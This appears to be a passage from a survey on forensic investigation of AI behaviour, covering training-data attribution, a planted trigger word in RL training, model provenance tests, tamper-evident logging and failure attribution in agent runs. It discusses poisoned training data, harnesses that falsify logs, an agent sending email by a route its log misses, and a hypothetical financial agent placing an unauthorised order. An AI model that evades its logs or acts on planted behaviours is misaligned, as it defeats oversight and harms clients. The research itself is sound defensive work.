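Deleting the chosen examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones, and counting them twice lowered the score when it should have raised it. Only rewriting worked as intended, and its advantage over random selection was inconsistent. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the chosen ones, which lowered it to 0.334.

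The deletion result is the one that matters for attribution, because influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of deleting examples. The success with rewriting shows that changing these examples is a good way to teach the model something new, but not that the original examples taught it what it does now.

Rosser and Lee reported a similar result in July 2026 in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried many standard attribution methods on broad habits that OLMo models acquire in fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the examples that the methods identified and retraining often had very little effect. The finding may depend on which data one changes, since a reader who attempted a quick replication commented under the post that removing bold type from the right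 data did help.

One explanation is that the scores are wrong. Another is that so many examples teach these habits that removing a few per cent changes nothing. A small batch of poisoned examples should be easier to deal with, since the behaviour may have no other source. In *DATE-LM*, retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the model safer. So the developer of the financial assistant's model has some reason to try attribution, but it should retrain without the suspect examples before blaming them.

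### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the training data are responses that the model itself generates, called rollouts. Training reinforces the rollouts that earn a high reward. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-weight model to see whether attribution methods could trace it. After a short warm-up on ten written examples, the model received a bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps for some of the rollouts that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". It learned to produce this word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz".

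An earlier, closely matched experiment confirmed that the rewarded rollouts caused the behaviour. Retraining without them made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference.

The attribution methods mostly found the training steps at which the model learned anything at all, and among those steps every method was close to chance. About 40 per cent of the rollouts they ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9 per cent by chance, but ranking steps by the size of their gradient, without any reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if they all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients.

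Nautiyal then scored individual responses newly generated from a saved checkpoint. A response's fluency, as measured by the model, predicted whether it contained the nonsense word at least as well as any gradient method did. Once corrected for fluency, the results varied between training runs. The main method ranked a response with the word above one without it 49, 62 and 63 per cent of the time in three runs, where guessing would give 50. On a new set of responses from the second run, the figure fell from 62 to 53 per cent. A researcher who tested only that run, with only one set of responses, could have reported a success.

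In all three runs, the gradient for the nonsense word itself, measured where the word occurred in real responses, pointed in a consistent direction. Over a whole response, the gradients of the other tokens obscure those of the few nonsense-word tokens. Yu and colleagues found the same effect in documents.

### Searching the training data for matching text

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

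1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, judged by how rare their tokens are. The number kept is 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 for a response of average length (458 tokens).
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
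5. Rank the documents by how well they match the prompt and the whole response, using BM25.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the system looks up phrases in a sorted index of the training data, much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. For the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", it returns documents that contain those words, often with the address of the original web page.

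A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it contributed to the output. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it.

The search also misses sources that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code breaks it into short fragments that match many files, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method's.

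For the financial assistant, a sensible first step would be to search the fine-tuning data for the name of the fraudulent product, which takes only seconds. If the name turns up in examples that nobody can account for, the developer can retrain without them and check whether the model still recommends the product. If the name doesn't turn up, the fine-tuning data may have taught the model a more general tendency, such as recommending any product advertised with a guaranteed return.

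### Which stage of training was responsible

Sometimes knowing which stage of training produced a behaviour is enough. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins.

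The count shows where the habit was strongest, but fixing it was more complicated. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions fell after the company retired the personality in March 2026, then rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and a feedback loop in training had already spread the habit from the personality to other responses. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

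A developer that has saved checkpoints can give each one the same prompt and see when a behaviour first appears. This does not show what would have happened without a given stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a stage as the difference between the actual model and one that skipped that stage's updates but went through every other stage.

The method estimates a training stage's effect on a behaviour without retraining. The record of the training run shows how far each step of the stage moved the weights. The method calculates how later steps would have changed each movement, adds up what remains, and multiplies the total by the slope of the behaviour with respect to the weights. In the simplest case, each later step multiplies the movement by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. Suppose a stage moved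 a weight by 2.0 and ten more steps followed, each with $\eta h = 0.1$. The remaining movement is 2.0 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, so later training has erased about two thirds of it. If the curvature had the opposite sign, the movement would grow to 2.0 × 1.1¹⁰ = 5.2.

The full version also accounts for momentum (the part of earlier updates that carries over) and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). It needs a detailed record of the run, including the state of the optimiser, and it assumes that small changes have proportional effects. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage began, so early stages are the hardest to judge.

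To test the estimates, they trained models in three stages on different data and retrained them with each stage skipped. These are the correlations between the estimated and actual effects:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Diagnosis from chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

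The first stage was the hardest in two of the three tasks, but not for the X-rays. The models were small or medium-sized, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method works at the scale of commercial ones. The method also assumes a simpler optimiser than AdamW, and Deng and colleagues found that this difference can matter a great deal. When poisoned examples were spread evenly across a training run, the method could barely identify which batches contained them.

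Even an exact answer needs careful interpretation. Almost everything a language model does depends on pretraining, because without it fine-tuning would start from random weights, so an investigator learns little from finding that a particular output depends on it too. The effects of separate stages also may not add up to the total effect. If pretraining taught the model about a scam and fine-tuning taught it to recommend investments, skipping either stage could prevent the fraudulent recommendation, and each would be credited with all of it.

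The order of the stages matters because later training partly overwrites earlier training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that even within a single stage, where the examples were in random order, models on average gave a higher probability to examples they had processed later. Moving a poisoned batch from the start of training to the end could therefore strengthen its effect. The standard influence function cannot account for such a change in order because its formula treats the training data as an unordered set.

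### Whether one model descends from another

The training stage that produced the output may have taken place at another company. Many developers fine-tune an open model, so the supplier of the financial assistant's model might have inherited the poisoned weights. Documentation often doesn't show which model another was built from. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million repositories and cites an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of the site's models have no documented parent.

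An investigator who has the weights of two models can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests that calculate how likely the similarities between two models would be if they had been trained independently. The tests still detected a relationship between Llama 2 and a version that a developer had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B.

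Without the suspect model's weights, the original developer can still test whether that model derives from its own by using the order of its training data. In the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the developer takes a sample of its training examples, obtains the probability that the suspect model gives to each one, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the examples' position in the original training run. Because the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should not systematically give later examples higher probabilities, whatever data it was trained on. The developer can therefore calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, this probability was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

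If the developer has only text from the suspect model, it needs several hundred thousand tokens of it. A few hundred are enough if the developer can repeat the last part of its training run several times with the data in a different order. An outside investigator cannot run any of these tests without the developer's training data and the order in which it was used.

Other methods compare only what the two models write. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a suspect model agrees with its alleged parent more often than unrelated control models do. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the probabilities of single-token answers. Its nearest match belonged to the right model family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance, which can help identify a suspect but is far too weak to support an accusation. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that independently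 trained models that learned from similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant. *TokenPrint* (2026) therefore offers its output comparison as a way to generate hypotheses for closer testing.

The more a model is trained after being derived from a base model, the harder it is to recognise where it came from. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) measured this for image generators. As fine-tuning continued, a model's fingerprint moved away from its base model's, in one case from a distance of 0.70 to 1.45, although the base model remained the nearest match.

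A behaviour can also pass between models that share no weights, when a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests methods for comparing weights, counts such imitators as unrelated to the original. By that standard, a supplier could truthfully report that its model does not descend from a poisoned one, even if its model had learned the fraudulent recommendation from the poisoned model's answers.

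## What a log must record for a decision to be replayed

The firm can test whether a document or a line of its system prompt caused the disputed output only if it still has the exact input. An agent's output comes from a trajectory, the ordered sequence of model calls, tool calls and results in one run. To replay a trajectory, an investigator re-runs it from the stored record, with or without one change. Replay requires a record of everything that could have affected the result, and most logs contain much less.

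### What an ordinary log leaves out

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), written on behalf of the software company JFrog, specifies a log for coding agents. The log must include a session identifier, the name and version of the harness (the software that runs the model and calls tools for it), and a list of timestamped events. These events include prompts, the model's written reasoning, tool calls with their results, and replies. The model's name is optional, and none of the listed fields records random numbers, output probabilities or the type of hardware.

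Suppose the financial assistant kept a log like this. It shows that a client asked about savings at 10:02, that the assistant searched the firm's files and received the fraudulent brochure, and that it placed an order a few seconds later. The client's lawyer asks whether it would have placed the order without the brochure. An engineer deletes the brochure and runs the conversation again, and this time the assistant places no order. The brochure may be the reason, but there are other possible explanations:

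- The sampler drew different random numbers.
- The supplier had updated the model or moved it to different hardware.
- The search returned another document in the brochure's place.
- The client's account balance had changed.

The log does not contain enough information to rule out any of these.

### Four levels of record

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works out what a company would have to record for someone to establish afterwards which step caused a decision. The specification has twelve requirements, grouped into cumulative levels:

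| Level | What an investigator can do | What the record adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Monitor the system as a whole | A general description of the system, and logs as detailed as the company chooses |
| L1 | Reconstruct the steps behind one decision | The order, type, inputs and outputs of the steps, and the rule that defines the outcome |
| L2 | Re-run the decision with one step changed | Randomness, output probabilities, serving software and hardware, the side effects of tools, and the outside state that tools read |
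| L3 | Defend or contest the resulting attribution | Longer retention, links between different companies' records, and full reporting of the estimated effects |

L1 mostly depends on how carefully the software writes its log. For each step, the log must record an identifier for the run, the step's position in the run, and the identifier of the step whose output it used. Less obviously, a fixed rule must decide whether the outcome occurred, without any call to a model. Such a rule can check whether the assistant placed an order for this product. If a language model had to judge whether the advice was misleading, the randomness in its judgement would affect every estimate. The unauthorised transaction is therefore much easier to investigate than the weeks of steering that preceded it.

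Mahale thinks that most monitoring software already reaches L1, and that the important jump is from there to L2, where it becomes possible to estimate the effect of a step. L3 depends partly on cooperation. The firm holds the prompts and documents while the supplier holds the model's records, so both need to store a shared identifier that links them. The specification also asks companies to keep these records as long as the system's technical documentation. (The EU's AI Act sets minimums of six months for logs and ten years for documentation.)

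No company has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale estimated its costs by reasoning rather than measurement.

### Recorded randomness and output probabilities

Many programs draw random numbers from a generator that moves forward with each draw. If the assistant writes a search query of six words in the original run and seven in the changed run, the extra draws shift the random numbers used in every later step, including the decision to place an order. A step that had no effect on that decision can then appear as influential as the one that determined it.

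Mahale solves this by computing the random numbers for each step from a key made up of the run's identifier, the step's position and the repetition number. The key doesn't include the text of the conversation, so step five gets the same random numbers however long the earlier query was. This takes no extra effort if developers build it in from the start, but they can't add it to a run that has already happened.

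Sharing random numbers still leaves some unnecessary differences between the runs. In the earlier example of three products, removing a document changed their chances of being picked from 30, 40 and 30 per cent to 40, 55 and 5 per cent. With the sampler that lays the products end to end on a line, the same random number picks the same product in both runs 65 per cent of the time. The highest possible agreement is 75 per cent, the sum of the smaller chance for each product (30 + 40 + 5). A method called maximal coupling achieves this, but it needs both sets of probabilities when it draws.

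The gap can be much larger with a realistic vocabulary. Mahale compared artificial probability distributions that could agree at most 82 per cent of the time. Sharing a random number gave 63 per cent agreement in one case with 32 tokens, but only 0.4 per cent in another with 100,000. These calculations did not use a real language model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Maximal coupling, like the two samplers compared earlier, is only one possible assumption about what would have happened.

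Storing the probabilities takes more space than any other requirement. With a 100,000-token vocabulary and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for a 500-token reply take up 100 megabytes, while the reply itself takes up roughly 2 kilobytes. A company could store a sufficient summary instead, or recompute the probabilities if it can reproduce the original run exactly. Mahale expects companies to resist this requirement, and notes that the estimates would still be possible without it, but less precise.

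### Why temperature zero is not enough

The same prompt can produce different answers even with random sampling turned off. The temperature setting controls how much the sampler's choices vary, and at zero the sampler always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the answers can still differ.

Computers store most of a model's values with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 also gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and everything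 after that token may then differ.

The same request can produce different results because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but an individual user has no control over the other requests. Another common explanation is that the many parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor and got exactly the same result every time.

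Mahale reports that in the Lab's experiment, one prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, which first diverged at the 103rd token. After the Lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a widely used open-source program for running models that now offers these batch-invariant kernels as an option. The kernels can be slower, because the fastest way to split a sum often depends on the batch size. They also guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software versions. L2 therefore requires recording the model version, its numerical precision, the software and kernel versions, the type of processor, and whether the kernels were batch-invariant.

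The financial firm rents its model, so it cannot choose the kernels and may have to rely on the supplier to tell it which version ran. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model and settings that produced it, which they describe as a missing capability.

Without a repeatable model, the firm can still measure how much replays vary by re-running the unchanged conversation many times and counting how often the outcome differs. If 6 of 100 unchanged replays end without an order, and 7 of 100 do so when the brochure is missing, the firm has no evidence that the brochure mattered. Mahale's rule is that nobody should report an effect smaller than this background variation.

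### What the tools read and changed

An agent's decision also depends on the outside world at the time. If the assistant checked a client's balance and a product's price, a replay next week needs the old values, so L2 requires the log to store what each tool read and when.

The log stores results only for the calls the assistant made. In a replay without the brochure, the assistant might search for something else, and the log would have no results for that search. The investigator would then need a copy of the firm's files as they were on the day of the original decision. This copy is easy to make in advance, but the firm may not be able to reconstruct it after employees have added and deleted documents.

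Some tools must not run again during a replay, because placing a second real order, for example, would cause new harm. Mahale requires companies to declare whether each tool is free of side effects, safe to repeat, reversible or unsafe. The replay program must block the unsafe ones and record that it did so. If it silently substituted a made-up result, the estimate would depend on a value that readers of the report didn't know about.

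### How a hash chain reveals changes

In a dispute, the other side may suspect that someone has edited the log. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses a hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes.

1. The software writes the first entry, $e_1$, and computes its hash, $h_1 = H(e_1)$.
2. It copies $h_1$ into the second entry and computes a hash of the two together, $h_2 = H(e_2, h_1)$.
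3. It continues in the same way, so each hash depends on all the earlier entries: $h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$.
4. An auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning and checks that they match the stored ones.

Suppose a log has eight entries and someone changes the amount of an order in the third from £5,000 to £500. The third entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the fourth. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute every hash from the third onwards.

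Anyone who controls the log can quickly rewrite the hash chain, so the chain alone offers little protection against the log's owner. The usual remedy is a checkpoint, in which the firm regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party. If someone later rewrites the chain, it will no longer match that hash. The firm can also sign the entries with a secret key, which shows that the holder of the key produced them.

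### An intact log can be incomplete

Neither method can reveal an event that the software never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that emails documents. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and contains three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway separately logged four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

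An outside checkpoint would not help if the entry was never logged, because the hashes would cover only the three recorded emails. Zhao proves more generally that if a violation could have happened without changing any record outside the agent's control, no check of the agent's own log can establish that all its actions followed a policy.

Refuting a claim like "a person approved every external email" takes much less evidence than proving it. An auditor needs only one authentic external email and a complete list of approvals that does not include it. If the company lost an hour of approvals in a storage migration, an email missing from the list may have been approved during that hour.

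In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested hash chains on a real coding agent, aider. They made its harness omit one of the model's replies from the log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence to the log in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash-chain check because the harness computed the hashes after writing the false entries.

Dai and colleagues also found gaps in records they had not altered. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one other kind of rejection, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. A replay from such a record would start from the wrong history. Kainan and Hershman are therefore too optimistic when they state that a modern harness records the whole run, and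 Mahale may be too optimistic in thinking that most systems already reach L1. Still, only 33 of the 365 unaltered records they checked would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Careful reading does not reliably catch such problems. When the researchers altered one passage in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered versions and 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37 and 10 per cent respectively.

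Comparing the harness's own record with a second one made outside the harness worked far better. For the second record, Dai and colleagues logged the messages between harness and model and the processes the harness started, then looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two records. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

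None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check in this way. For the financial assistant, the supplier's copy of the model calls and the broker's list of orders could serve as such a record, but they would cover only actions that passed through those two companies. An email sent directly from the firm's own server would appear in neither.

Logging products are also hard to compare because there is no standard measure of how complete a record is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and which evidence they used. Mahale reports that the survey's June version rated the field's metrics as merely proposed, with no agreed definitions and no adopted way of testing them. Two vendors could each advertise 95 per cent coverage even if one counted tool calls and the other counted all the inputs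 to each call. The survey also found no common format for the records and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence to final action.

### What disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. They adapt a rule from conventional computer forensics, which says that investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first.

| Evidence, shortest-lived first | Can an investigator recover it? |
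| --- | --- |
| Activations and other values in the processor's memory | Rarely, and usually only with tools installed beforehand |
| The full text given to the model | Only if the software stored or intercepted it |
| Requests and tool calls in transit | Only if someone was capturing the traffic |
| Working memory of the server | In principle, but the tools are immature |
| Logs of requests and responses | Usually, if logging was on |
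| The documents available for retrieval | Yes, but they keep changing |
| The agent's saved memory and records of tool calls | Yes, if the software keeps them |
| Weights and checkpoints | Yes, for whoever holds them |
| Training data and its history | Yes, but usually only for the original developer |

The ranking is a proposal, and company policies can change the order. A firm that deletes its logs every month, for example, may still have documents from a year ago. Losing the activations is also less serious than their position in the ranking suggests. A developer with the right weights and the exact input can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences, and then trace the output as described earlier, but this is impossible without the input.

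### What to keep, and the cost of keeping it

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and operators keep three kinds of information for investigators:

- **Activity logs.** These should contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that parses the model's replies, as well as the model's written reasoning. A harmful order could result from a filter that dropped a warning before the model received it.
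- **System documentation.** This includes the exact version, the random seeds and temperature, and a log of changes to the training data and the surrounding software.
- **Information about tools.** This includes errors, how the agent gained access, and the state of a tool before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete activity logs for a default period and extending that period if an investigation requires it. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its policies. The financial assistant steered clients for several weeks, so under a 30-day policy the earliest conversations could have disappeared before anyone complained. They would keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more harmful, such as for agents that help with financial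 decisions or can make purchases.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing by default for some approved customers, which may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues accept such agreements but suggest strict rules about who can get one, which might at least reduce deliberate misuse.

Storage costs and privacy concerns limit how long companies keep complete logs. The assistant's logs would contain clients' questions, balances and account details, and other agents' logs can contain passwords. Ezell and colleagues propose publishing only redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller records on request.

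Redaction can conflict with tamper evidence, since it may remove the material that an auditor needs to check. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to protect the structure of a record, meaning which steps occurred, in what order and how they were connected. An auditor could then detect a deleted step without reading a client's messages. Mahale's specification similarly allows a log to hold only the hash of a message while the text is kept in restricted storage. If the firm later deletes the text for privacy reasons, the hash chain will still verify, but nobody can replay that step.

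## Which step of an agent's run caused the failure

Even a complete trajectory does not tell the firm where the run went wrong. Suppose the log of the unauthorised transaction contains four steps (again invented):

1. The assistant searches the firm's files and receives the fraudulent brochure.
2. It writes a plan to buy the product for the client.
3. It calls the order tool.
4. It tells the client that the order went through.

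Researchers call the search for the step that caused an agent's run to fail failure attribution. If step 3 does the damage while carrying out a plan made in step 2, the fault may lie in the plan, and fixing step 3 may not correct it. Many systems divide the work among several agents, such as a planner and a web searcher, so the investigator must also identify the responsible agent.

### Definitions of the decisive step

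The most widely used definition comes from the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

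$$i^* = \min\{\, i \mid Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

where $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ is the run that would have followed a correction of step $i$, and $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one.

The definition depends on what counts as a correction. A different search in step 1 might have avoided the brochure and saved the run, but searching the firm's files was reasonable. Someone who doesn't consider the search an error will name step 2 instead.

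Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's job. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it two steps later, they blame the second agent, because until then the system could still have recovered. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is to blame, because correcting the invented fact would also have saved the run. *SearchAuditor* (2026) takes the same approach as Who&When, with instructions to find the step that first put the run on the wrong course, even if the agent could still have recovered later.

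Sometimes no single correction would prevent the failure. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In other cases, it is unclear which agent made the error. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a place within a five-minute walk. The final answer did not meet that condition, either because the planning agent left something out at step 14 or because the browsing agent was careless at step 16.

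Many failures have no decisive step in the strict sense. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed failed customer-service runs to find the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a change. Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. For these, the benchmark labels the point where the agent stopped, but only by convention.

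Human annotators therefore often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps that led to each failure. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the steps that anyone marked, and only one person marked 56.1 per cent of them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls the task inherently ambiguous but reports almost perfect agreement on one set of runs (a kappa of 0.91). Its annotators had to choose a single step, the earliest if several qualified, which may explain part of the difference.

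### Asking a language model to read the log

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model and ask which step was decisive. In 2025, the best method on Who&When named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time. The benchmark has 126 logs from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system, whose logs run to as many as 130 steps. The table shows how often later methods found the right step:

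| Method | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-built system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log in one prompt, as reported by Liao and colleagues | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| CHIEF, from Wang, Wu and colleagues | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA, from Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |

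EMFA starts at the point where the failure became visible and traces the information used there back through the log. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without making progress. These two searches give at most four candidates, and a language model predicts whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. EMFA does not re-run anything, so its "counterfactual verification" is an untested prediction.

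The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 and 28 logs, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. A single log would change the last column by 3.6 points. Still, a simple prompt to a 2026 model seems to do about as well as EMFA's elaborate procedure, which used the much older GPT-4o.

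A model trained for the task can do better. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report that their trained model scored 63.3 per cent on a different benchmark, TracerTraj, against 32.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that accuracy fell with log length in the original Who&When tests, from around 15 per cent for logs of ten steps to almost zero for those approaching 100.

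Part of the problem is that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 per cent of the 184 failures, a developer could not reliably find the error from such a log. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes the inputs and the system's configuration. A log-reading agent found the right step 30 per cent of the time with this extra information and 17 per cent without it. It named the right agent 66 per cent of the time with the information and 54 per cent without it. Letting it re-run the system from suspect steps raised its step accuracy to 33 per cent.

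### Whether models know more than they report

Zheng and colleagues investigated whether models fail at this task because they lack the information or because their answers don't reflect it. They ran seven small open models on the logs and took the hidden state at the last token of each step. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on these states to pick out the step that the annotators had labelled. On the logs from automatically assembled teams, the probe found the right step 47.6 per cent of the time using Qwen 7B's hidden states, while the best of three prompting methods found it 14.3 per cent of the time with the same model. They call this the "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

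They also tried to make the models report this information, with a method they call grafting:

1. Find the attention heads that most often attend to the labelled step in the training examples.
2. Find the heads that contribute most to the step number the model writes as its answer.
3. On a new log, let the first set of heads vote for a step, and add a signal for that step's number to the second set.

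This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2 per cent, which shows that the signal is usable. It is less clear that the signal reflects the cause of the failure. The probe was trained on the benchmark's labels, so it may have learned which steps annotators tend to choose. Even with the tiny Qwen 0.5B, it scored 36.5 per cent. The study did not probe the large commercial models, whose weights are not public.

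Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always picks the last step as the cause of the failure. It was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time without using the log's contents, but its accuracy fell to near chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. They therefore propose reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that uses only a step's position. Their own methods were no more accurate than that rule on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems were still clearly more accurate than it on other data.

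Creating failures deliberately can also make labels more reliable. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro inserts one error into a successful run and keeps the result only if the run then fails. This has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, though an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in these runs, there is sometimes more than one acceptable answer to which step caused the failure.

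### Correcting a step and running the agent again

An investigator can try a correction instead of judging whether it would have worked. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model write three corrected versions of each step and work out what would have followed. A step's responsibility score is 1 if any of the three turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent).

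Only 201 of those repairs, all on programming tasks, were confirmed by executing the result. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted the outcome. The score is also a better measure of where a run can be repaired than of where it went wrong. A corrected last step could contain the right answer and score 1 even if the run went wrong much earlier.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well models diagnose failures. It starts with 62 failed runs by small models in a simulated back office of an online shop. A larger model reads each run and proposes one replacement action at one step. A program restores the simulation to the moment before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The placebo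 matters because agents often succeed on a second try. When the program restarted the runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Three of the diagnoses were:

| Proposed change | Success with the change | Success with the original action | Score |
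| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7: send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1: look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: refund a different amount at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The first two proposals both helped, although they are nine steps apart. A benchmark with one correct answer per run would have marked at least one of them wrong.

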